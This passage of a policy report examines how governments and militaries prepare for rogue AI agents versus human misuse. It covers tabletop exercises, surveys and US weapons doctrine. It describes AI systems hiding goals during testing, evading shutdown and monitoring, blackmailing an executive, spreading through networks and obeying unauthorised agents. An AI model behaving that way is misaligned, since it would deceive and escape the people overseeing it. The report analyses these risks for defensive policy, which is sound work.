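| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
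| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads further | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. To contain the agents, the two governments would probably have to tell each other which networks were infected, and neither would want to do that while the other was preparing for war. Waiting for better evidence would also give the agents more time to spread.

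An example with invented numbers shows how hard the choice could be. Suppose that mobilising against China does 10 units of damage if a rogue AI was responsible, while cooperating with China does 4 units if China was responsible. To minimise expected damage, officials should mobilise only if they are more than 71% sure that China was responsible (10 divided by 14). If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would be 29%. Two advisers who agree about the evidence could therefore recommend opposite policies because they estimate the losses differently.

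Fear of another attack made the players favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Their reaction is understandable, but it adds pressure to act when the government is most likely to blame the wrong party.

The players also looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government can start on any of these without first choosing between the two threat models.

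The week between turns was fairly realistic, since OpenAI needed nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI volunteered its records, whereas RAND's players received the answer from their briefers. The players wanted to know who owned or had built the agents and, separately, whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. If investigators traced the agents to a Chinese laboratory, the president would still not know whether Beijing had ordered the attack or had lost control of its own system. An ordered attack would be an act of war, but a loss of control would make China a victim too, and probably the government with the most useful information.

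### What the players found missing

In all four runs, players wanted to switch off the machines most at risk but doubted the government could. They didn't know which systems were vulnerable. They would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them foreign, and had no ready way to get it. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a compromised robot might ignore an electronic command.

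All four groups also wanted:

- faster ways to analyse AI-enabled attacks and trace them to their source
- a means of striking back at the rogue agents
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis
- AI tools for defending networks, although not every player argued for these

Secure communications came up in only one run. That seems an oversight, because agents that had compromised the world's telecommunications could monitor or block almost everything else on the list. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and their members disagreed about whether civilians should destroy potentially dangerous machines. Some players thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

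The players also wanted to understand the agents' aims and psychology so they could communicate with them. Goldstein's proposals for avoiding a war with an AI assume that the AI can bargain. Because the agents never replied to anyone, the exercise couldn't test whether officials would offer a deal or trust one.

### Last-resort options

The players' ideas for striking back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a later paper by one of the exercise's authors, considers three measures at the extreme end of that range. Each has global reach, and the United States could in theory take it quickly and alone.

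The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings would protect some of the equipment inside them, and the pulse could do more harm to the power grids people need than to the AI. The detonations would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. A global internet shutdown would slow the AI's spread and coordination, but it would disrupt essential services and probably leave many connections working. The remaining option, sending specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one, is speculative, and people could lose control of those programs too.

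Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance planning matter more. His conclusion applies to an AI that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and poses a catastrophic threat. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Local measures were enough to end the Hugging Face incident, so the paper supports acting early but doesn't show that every response would fail.

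AI companies are also building emergency shutdown mechanisms. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### A criminal crisis in Europe and a confused one in Washington

Three exercises built around the human-operator threat model offer the most useful comparison. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, and based them on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review by AI experts. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT,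 a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

The European players knew from the start that criminals were responsible. They spent much of their time deciding whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they wanted governments to agree beforehand on the thresholds for one. They also had a political problem that the Americans did not, because their government had funded FlowGPT's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. In the first turn they could put pressure on the company, but they lost that leverage once criminals could use the open-weight model.

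Even so, the European and American players wanted much the same things: stronger infrastructure, independent experts who could assess an AI model quickly, plans for informing the public, and international arrangements made before the crisis. The shortage of experts left European ministers dependent on the developer's account of its own product, and left the American players unable to tell what was attacking them. A government that hired such experts because it feared criminals would also be better prepared for a rogue agent. The main exception is the relationship with a rival power, which had to change completely when the suspected attacker changed.

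The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, combined the two threats in an exercise on 8 April 2025, held alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then signs of foreign interference, and then hints that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence. Some participants played US agencies such as the CIA, and others played foreign governments, including China's. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

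With players representing China, this format could in principle show how Beijing might misread an American response, which an exercise with only US officials cannot. But the institute's account describes the questions the teams struggled with, not what they decided, so it is weaker evidence than RAND's. One of the hosts later wrote about early warning with two colleagues in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the problem that Bollinger and colleagues addressed with their signs of an uncontrolled agent.

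### What a tabletop exercise can show

A tabletop exercise is good at exposing gaps in plans and authority. If a former deputy secretary plays a familiar role and cannot say who would order a company to disable its robots, there is probably no well-known procedure for it. The evidence is weaker when the player is an analyst, who may never have seen the government's classified plans. RAND's researchers set out to list missing capabilities and plans, so they were bound to find some. Those that came up in every run deserve more weight than those that came up once.

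An exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is, because the designers chose it. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, although it is unclear what form it would take. In all four runs, the second turn revealed a rogue AI regardless of what the players said or did. Rich Girven of RAND says that the aim of a wider series of 52 runs across nine scenarios is preparedness, not prediction.

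The designers also decided how severe the crisis was. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents, but in the scenario the agents had already spread through the world's computers. If the agents had been on 41 servers, as in the Hugging Face attack, the same players might have concluded that existing methods were good enough.

RAND plans further runs in which players may have tools for attributing attacks quickly. A stronger test would give only some groups those tools and compare the groups' advice. The attacker could also turn out to be human in half of the runs. If groups expecting a rogue AI were slow to recognise a Chinese attack, that would be a reason to train officials on more than one threat model.

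### What military officers say

Surveys of officers mostly cover AI as a tool. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. They received 134 replies, a 69% response rate, from officers with roughly 10 to 15 years of service. The respondents rated six statements on a five-point scale and could add comments.

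One survey statement was that advanced AI "could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations", including giving orders to soldiers. The officers were asked to assume that the law allowed this and that other NATO members had approved something similar. In their comments, many insisted that a person must decide on lethal force. Some would let AI command machines but not people, while others saw no harm in an AI giving an order when there was practically no alternative. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly support using AI for demanding tasks as long as a person remains on the loop.

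By autumn 2025, opinion had shifted markedly on another statement, that armies should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Most respondents now wanted to use AI as widely as possible, and argued that limits would give the enemy an advantage. Ngo and colleagues expect this competitive pressure to make people give up control, although these officers still wanted a person in charge. None of the six statements covered what should happen if an AI did something nobody had ordered.

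*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find which ones change people's answers. Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success. Lushenko cites a study of senior British officers with broadly similar results.

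These officers reported more conditional trust than Holbrook and colleagues' participants showed when they usually gave way to a robot that disagreed with them. Officers may be more careful, or people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition suits the human-operator model, but a deceptively aligned system would also earn that kind of trust.

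### What the public says

One survey asked the same people about both threats, though in broad terms. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries, including the United States and China. Fieldwork ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so it was almost over when the Iran war began.

The table gives average answers in three of the countries. Respondents rated the first three items from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), and the last three from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

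| Item | Germany | France | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 |
| AI identifies potential targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 |
| An AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 |
| Machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.13 |
| As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | 5.05 | 5.31 | 5.34 |
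| Unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence | 5.03 | 5.65 | 5.60 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of six military uses in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. This is surprising because people strongly agree that machines should never decide on life and death alone. The survey item describes a defensive system that attacks enemy units, which may have made it easier to accept. About a quarter of the German and British respondents and a third of the French ones had no opinion and did not rate it.

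The table doesn't show that people worry more about killer robots than about losing control of AI. Respondents agreed that machines "should never" do one thing and that AI "could" lead to another, and someone can agree with both statements while thinking the second outcome very unlikely. Wording may also explain some of the gap between Germany and the other two countries, because the German original of the last item says that unchecked AI development "will" be an existential threat.

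People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With other attitudes and demographics held constant, each extra point on the seven-point risk scale was associated with about a tenth of a point more support. The pattern also held for the autonomous defence system alone. The researchers suggest that some people may think their country cannot do without a dangerous technology, or that people who consider AI important rate both its risks and its uses highly. The risk scale also covers unemployment and the manipulation of voters, so the result is not specifically about rogue AI. Still, campaigners should not assume that fear of rogue AI will turn people against autonomous weapons.

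Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports on a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group. In the poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when people believed that another country was working on them.

Some survey questions assume a human operator. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three US survey experiments that varied how autonomous a system was and measured, among other things, how much people blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. If an AI agent acted on a goal nobody gave it, there might be no operator to ask about.

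### What AI researchers say

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. Other respondents, chosen at random, estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

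The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take loss of control seriously, but planners should not use either figure as a measured risk. The answers are also three years old, so they predate the incidents of 2026. Researchers have since issued stronger warnings. According to Axios, several at Anthropic said in September 2026 that rogue AI could destroy humanity. But these researchers chose to speak out, so their views may not be typical.

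AI researchers have no special knowledge of how armies guard their weapons or how governments behave in a crisis, while most officers know little about how training shapes a model's goals. To compare the two threats, a survey would have to ask both groups the same specific questions. For example, it could ask how likely it is that, within five years, an autonomous weapon following its orders will kill more than 100 civilians by mistake, and how likely it is that an AI agent acting against its orders will kill more than 100 civilians in the same period.

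## What national military doctrine assumes

Rules for military AI are good evidence of the threats officials had in mind, because officials have to decide what could go wrong and who should prevent it when they write them. The threats in the main American texts are a faulty machine, a careless operator, an enemy and, since 2026, a supplier that might withdraw its product. The published portions do not name an AI system with aims of its own as a possible opponent, though some of the wording would cover one.

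| Text | Feared actor | Failure | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Users who make mistakes, makers of faulty software, an enemy who jams or hacks | An attack on something commanders did not mean to hit | Testing, training, senior approval, a way to switch the weapon off |
| Joint targeting publication (revised April 2026) | An enemy with faster AI | Choosing targets too slowly, or relying too much on AI | More automation, with commanders still responsible |
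| Presidential memorandum (5 June 2026) | Enemies and AI suppliers | AI that the military cannot use, steer or correct when it needs to | Several suppliers, contract clauses, testing |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill (June 2026) | Users and makers of unreliable systems | Force for which no person is responsible | Manual override, records, a database of incidents |
| Plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command (September 2026) | An enemy with cheap drones | Buying drones too slowly and at too high a price | A new command to speed up production |

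### Human judgment in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set guidelines for reducing failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the 2023 version has the same purpose. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't specify how many people, seconds or targets would be appropriate. The US government explained in an August 2018 paper that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of war and even functions of the same weapon. The directive also doesn't require a person to steer the weapon or approve each shot, because people can also exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use it. A Patriot crew that switches to automatic mode for ten minutes during a missile attack has exercised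 judgment about those ten minutes, but the same amount would be much too little for a drone that hunts trucks on a road full of civilian cars.

A flexible rule can survive changes in technology that would make a precise one obsolete, but violations of it are hard to prove. Many campaigners want a stricter standard, usually called meaningful human control.

Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request more input from the operator.

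That last requirement depends on the weapon detecting that something is wrong. Engineers can make a drone stop at a boundary on a map, and can check the boundary with separate software. Making it stop when it has misunderstood its commander's intentions is much harder, because it would have no reason to query the instruction.

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Pentagon's research chief in the first review and its acquisition chief in the second.

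A proposed weapon can skip this review if it meets any of the following conditions:

- It is only semi-autonomous, or an earlier approval covers it.
- It defends a base or a crewed vehicle or vessel against incoming objects, in attacks that are very fast or very large, and operators supervise it.
- It defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects, and operators supervise it.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

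Under these rules, the Ukrainian drone that steers itself into a truck its pilot has chosen would need no review, but a drone that searched an area and chose the truck itself would need one. The second drone would need another review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later changed substantially.

The rule has gaps. Testing, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a unit can operate a prototype extensively before the second review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need, although Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers.

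It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Programme managers may have kept their designs in the exempt categories to avoid the review, in which case it had some effect. Or the Pentagon may have approved weapons in secret. Congress has since required an annual report to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but the public does not receive it.

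The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help with reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the process without imposing major new limits.

### Tests for behaviour nobody intended

The directive's glossary defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". It lists causes such as human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks, tampering in the supply chain and unexpected situations on the battlefield. These are all human errors, breakdowns or outside events. However, the list is explicitly incomplete, and a weapon that had learned a goal of its own would not be performing as intended, so the directive could apply to misalignment as written.

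The harder question is whether the required safeguards would work.

| Requirement | Against an ordinary fault | Against a goal of the system's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic tests, including for unanticipated emergent behaviour | Finds faults that appear under realistic conditions | Finds the goal only if the system acts on it during tests |
| New tests after changes to the software | Finds faults that an update introduced | Has the same weakness as the first tests |
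| Monitoring after fielding | Shows whether conditions have changed | Helps if the system cannot alter its own records |
| Rapid reprogramming | Lets engineers correct the fault | May remove the goal, or teach the system to hide it better |
| A way to deactivate the system | Ends the attack | Works if people notice in time and the system cannot block them |

An example with invented numbers shows why passing tests is weaker evidence against a hidden goal than against an ordinary fault. Suppose that before testing, a weapon has a 20% chance of having an ordinary fault that would appear in one trial in a hundred, and a 2% chance of having an unwanted goal that it never reveals in tests. The weapon then passes 300 trials. A faulty weapon would do so only about 5% of the time, so the chance of an ordinary fault falls to about 1.2%. The chance of a hidden goal rises slightly to about 2.5%, roughly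 twice the chance of a fault, because the tests have made an ordinary fault less likely.

The directive also accepts some risk. Its glossary says that minimising failures doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. This makes sense for faults that occur at a known rate, because a commander can weigh them against the weapon's benefits, but a system that waited for a good opportunity wouldn't fail at a known rate.

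The provision closest to the AI-agency model is the Pentagon's principle that its AI must be "governable". Designers must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle would cover a rogue system as soon as it did something visible. But a missile battery could do a great deal of damage in minutes, and identifying the system responsible for an attack can take much longer. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

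The directive's scope is a bigger limitation, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been exempt, as would a staff agent that altered a target database. The directive therefore covers armed machines that are unlikely to have goals of their own, but not the software most likely to develop them.

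### Targeting doctrine that lets AI go first

The Joint Staff approved its revised targeting publication in April 2026 without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018, so details of the revision come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The chapter adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

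The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true now without contradicting the chapter, which concerns the future. The chapter doesn't authorise any particular weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply. But doctrine influences what officers train for and what they ask industry to build.

Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens when people are too busy to examine every strike. Suppose that software proposes 100 strikes in an hour and an officer has time to examine 30. The other 70 wait if every strike needs approval, but happen unexamined if strikes go ahead unless somebody objects. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, three or four mistaken strikes then go ahead unexamined each hour. An agent with a goal of its own would also benefit, because it would only need to avoid attracting attention. During the Hugging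 Face attack, one agent treated 40 seconds without an objection as permission.

The publication acknowledges some of this. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for AI-assisted decisions but does not supply them. It also makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tools they use. These provisions address automation bias and blame, which are both part of the human-operator model.

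The paper also suggests that AI could check information by comparing data from several platforms. That could have helped at Minab, but less if the same model had both proposed and checked the target.

Senior officers seem to share the publication's outlook. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could foresee AI deciding what to hit, according to the Associated Press, and that people must be confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That is a good standard, but an AI could meet it for years while being trusted was still useful to it.

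### The June memorandum and the missing directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. That description fits most of the memorandum, which orders agencies to remove barriers and make the newest commercial models widely available "without delay".

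Two of the memorandum's definitions are nevertheless closer to the AI-agency model than anything in the weapons directive. AI systems must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. They must also be steerable, meaning that people can "shape the internal behavior of a system" toward objectives they choose. Researchers who work on misalignment have much the same goal. The memorandum tells agencies to prioritize research on both properties, subject to available funding.

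The drafters may only have wanted AI that does what the government tells it. A perfectly steerable system would also pursue a criminal president's objectives, so steerability doesn't protect against misuse by the user. It does address the central worry about AI agency, but the memorandum gives no test for steerability, and nobody yet has a reliable way to inspect a large model's goals.

The memorandum's definition of an AI incident is less helpful. It covers degraded performance and the loss or leak of data, including from malfunctions and attacks. An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal might not fit that definition, because its performance would not be degraded.

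The memorandum is more explicit about AI companies. When American personnel depend on an AI system, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block its use or disable, degrade, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a reasonable protection for soldiers, who could die if a supplier switched off their software during a battle.

However, a supplier's ability to shut down a model could be a safeguard if the model was the problem. In July, OpenAI had the records that showed what its agents were doing, and it stopped them. A military customer that took this power away from its supplier would need its own staff with the knowledge to notice misbehaviour and the authority to act on it. It is also unclear whether the clause lets the government approve a company keeping an emergency shutdown, or only approve modifications.

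The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 was 3 September. The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article in Adevărul that relays a Washington Post report. The Pentagon may have finished a new text and kept it private, as it did with the targeting publication. If so, the law requires it to explain the changes to the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

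According to the memorandum, the purpose of the update is to adopt AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. This would be a useful rule for AI agents that pass tasks to one another, because an order from one agent to another would be valid only if it could be traced to a person with the authority to give it. The agents that accepted a GO from an unauthorised agent during the Hugging Face attack had no such rule. But the drafters are at least as likely to have been thinking about companies that restrict how the military uses their software as about AI agents.

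### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic probably explains some of the memorandum's emphasis on suppliers. Anthropic provided AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. It wanted the contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful.

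According to the Bloomberg report, Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that the technology was not yet reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. Better models could resolve the first objection within a few years, but the second would remain however reliable they became.

There is also a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the head of a private company. A supplier that decides which lawful operations it will support has a kind of veto over military policy, and the armed forces could discover this in the middle of a war. But a company knows its own product's weaknesses, and companies in other industries normally refuse to sell products for uses they can't safely perform. For example, an engine maker that warned an air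 force not to fly its engine above a certain altitude would not be undermining democratic control of the military.

Trump tried to bar every federal agency from using Claude, the Associated Press reported, and Hegseth wanted to classify Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national-security systems. Anthropic sued. A court ruling on whether the government may punish a supplier in this way would not settle whether a language model should control a weapon. The June memorandum later directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

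Neither side based its public case on AI agency. Anthropic had published the experiment in which its own model blackmailed an executive, so it could have argued that a model in a weapon might turn against its operators. The reported argument about reliability was easier for a defence ministry to accept, because armies routinely reject unreliable equipment. It also left the more unusual danger of a model turning against its operators out of a dispute that the president and the defence secretary were following.

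### A command for autonomous weapons

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would join the 11 existing combatant commands, each of which covers a region or a type of task. Vincent (2026) obtained guidance dated 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version of the command, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January.

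The command doesn't exist yet. The National Law Review explains that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. The November guidance says that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

Its approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. The mission was written for a war in which the enemy has many cheap drones and American procurement is too slow to match them. The war in Ukraine makes this a reasonable worry. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone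 capabilities*, Hegseth's speech listed "superintelligence" with cheap computing and advanced manufacturing as a cause of the spread of low-cost precision weapons. He treated it as a way to make weapons cheaper, not as a possible opponent.

The command could still affect both threat models through how it tests weapons. The Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. An organisation that must field large numbers of drones quickly would then also help decide whether they were ready. The Pentagon has an independent testing office, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the proposed budget for this year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

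Army guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles, scouts, supply boats and obstacle-clearing machines by fiscal year 2028. Most of these systems need only narrow software, so misidentified vehicles and lost signals are a bigger concern than AI agency.

### The unfinished defence bill

The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law and make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Systems would need human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

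The draft would prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft would not. A president could therefore make the decision personally while relying on AI for the list of targets and the assessment of whether an attack was under way.

The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful provision for the AI-agency model. OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving each other messages weeks before the break-in, and a record of such events across many units could reveal a pattern in incidents that each unit had dismissed as minor. The benefit would depend on whether units reported embarrassing incidents and whether the repository covered AI agents used for staff work and cyber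 operations as well as weapons.

Congress had not passed a final authorisation act for 2027 by mid-November, so the Senate committee's language could still change or disappear. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text.

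The committee's text could also return. It is based largely on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Other governments, and texts that mention AI agency

NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a governability principle very similar to the Pentagon's, including the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Britain's defence ministry said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as flexible as the American one, and it also assumes that the machine will obey when a person intervenes.

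British doctrine from 2017 defined an autonomous system very differently, as one that could understand higher-level intent and direction and choose a course of action from several alternatives. By that standard, the radar-hunting Harpy is only automated, and a capable AI agent might qualify as autonomous even if it had no weapon. The British definition was less useful for regulating the weapons that armies already had, but it described the systems that raise concerns about AI agency much better.

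China publishes little of its military doctrine. Its 2021 position paper on military AI calls for human control of weapons. Russia has accepted human control in principle but insists that each state should decide its form. These statements are weak evidence of what either country's armed forces do, since governments write them partly for foreign readers.

In civilian documents, some governments have described a version of the AI agency threat that the public statements on weapons left out. Britain's 2021 national AI strategy said the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A Chinese AI safety framework issued in 2024 warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

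The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study AI systems more advanced than today's, including AGI, and to propose policies for adopting and governing them. The committee is the natural place to consider loss of control, but its role is advisory, so it doesn't by itself require weapons programme managers to test for anything.

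A less prominent Pentagon rule may offer more immediate protection. A software instruction that took effect on 8 September treats AI-written code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. The rule is probably meant for bugs, but it applies regardless of why the code is wrong, so it would also make deliberate sabotage by an AI harder. Reviewers would still be more likely to catch a careless error than a change designed to look harmless.

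### Whether the silence is a mistake

Directive 3000.09 doesn't mention AI agency, and the omission is partly sound judgment. Most weapon software can't form plans, so making engineers prove that a missile seeker has no hidden goals would waste their time. Requiring them to certify that a large model has none would achieve little until someone can reliably detect such goals. The most useful protections against a rogue agent, such as limits on its network access, also have to apply to data centres and headquarters, which a weapons directive doesn't cover.

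That defence works only if some other rule covers the systems the directive leaves out. The Army's planned agent for attacking enemy networks is a cyberspace capability, and Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes it, only supports decisions. Both can therefore avoid the senior review, although they are better at planning than the drones that must go through it. An officer might reasonably assume that these agents had passed at least as strict a review as a drone.

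The new directive could reduce the problem without discussing machine minds at length. Its list of failures could include a system pursuing an objective that no authorised person gave it, which would make clear that existing duties to test, monitor and deactivate apply to misalignment. The Pentagon could also require that a weapon's software have no control over the means of shutting the weapon down. Both changes are compatible with Tan's preference for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

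Rules for agents that don't control weapons belong in the other documents that the June memorandum ordered. A policy on governing AI in national-security systems and a classified annex were due by 3 September, and a joint strategy on AI risk and a set of testing methods were due a month later. If those documents limit what agents may change, require orders to come from a person and prevent agents from tampering with the off-switch, the weapons directive can reasonably omit such rules. Otherwise, an agent that has had no comparable review could rewrite the target list for a hundred carefully reviewed drones.

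## What international negotiations assume

Governments have been discussing common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The diplomats' main goal, like that of the American directive, is to make sure that the people who use a weapon can foresee and limit what it does. The United States and China have also reached two understandings that are closer to the AI-agency model, but these contain far less detail.

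### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention is a framework, with its restrictions set out in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it.

Members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Real governments influence each other, and few want to be the only one to object. But because any state can block a proposal, supporters often weaken it in advance to satisfy the most reluctant one.

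A state can decline to join a new protocol, so it doesn't need this veto to protect itself. The veto lets it stop the other members from adopting one. The best argument for consensus is that rules rejected by the main military powers would mostly restrain countries with few autonomous weapons. Still, the convention hasn't banned a type of weapon since blinding lasers in 1995. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions eventually went outside the convention and agreed on their own treaty in 2008.

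### What the experts agreed in September

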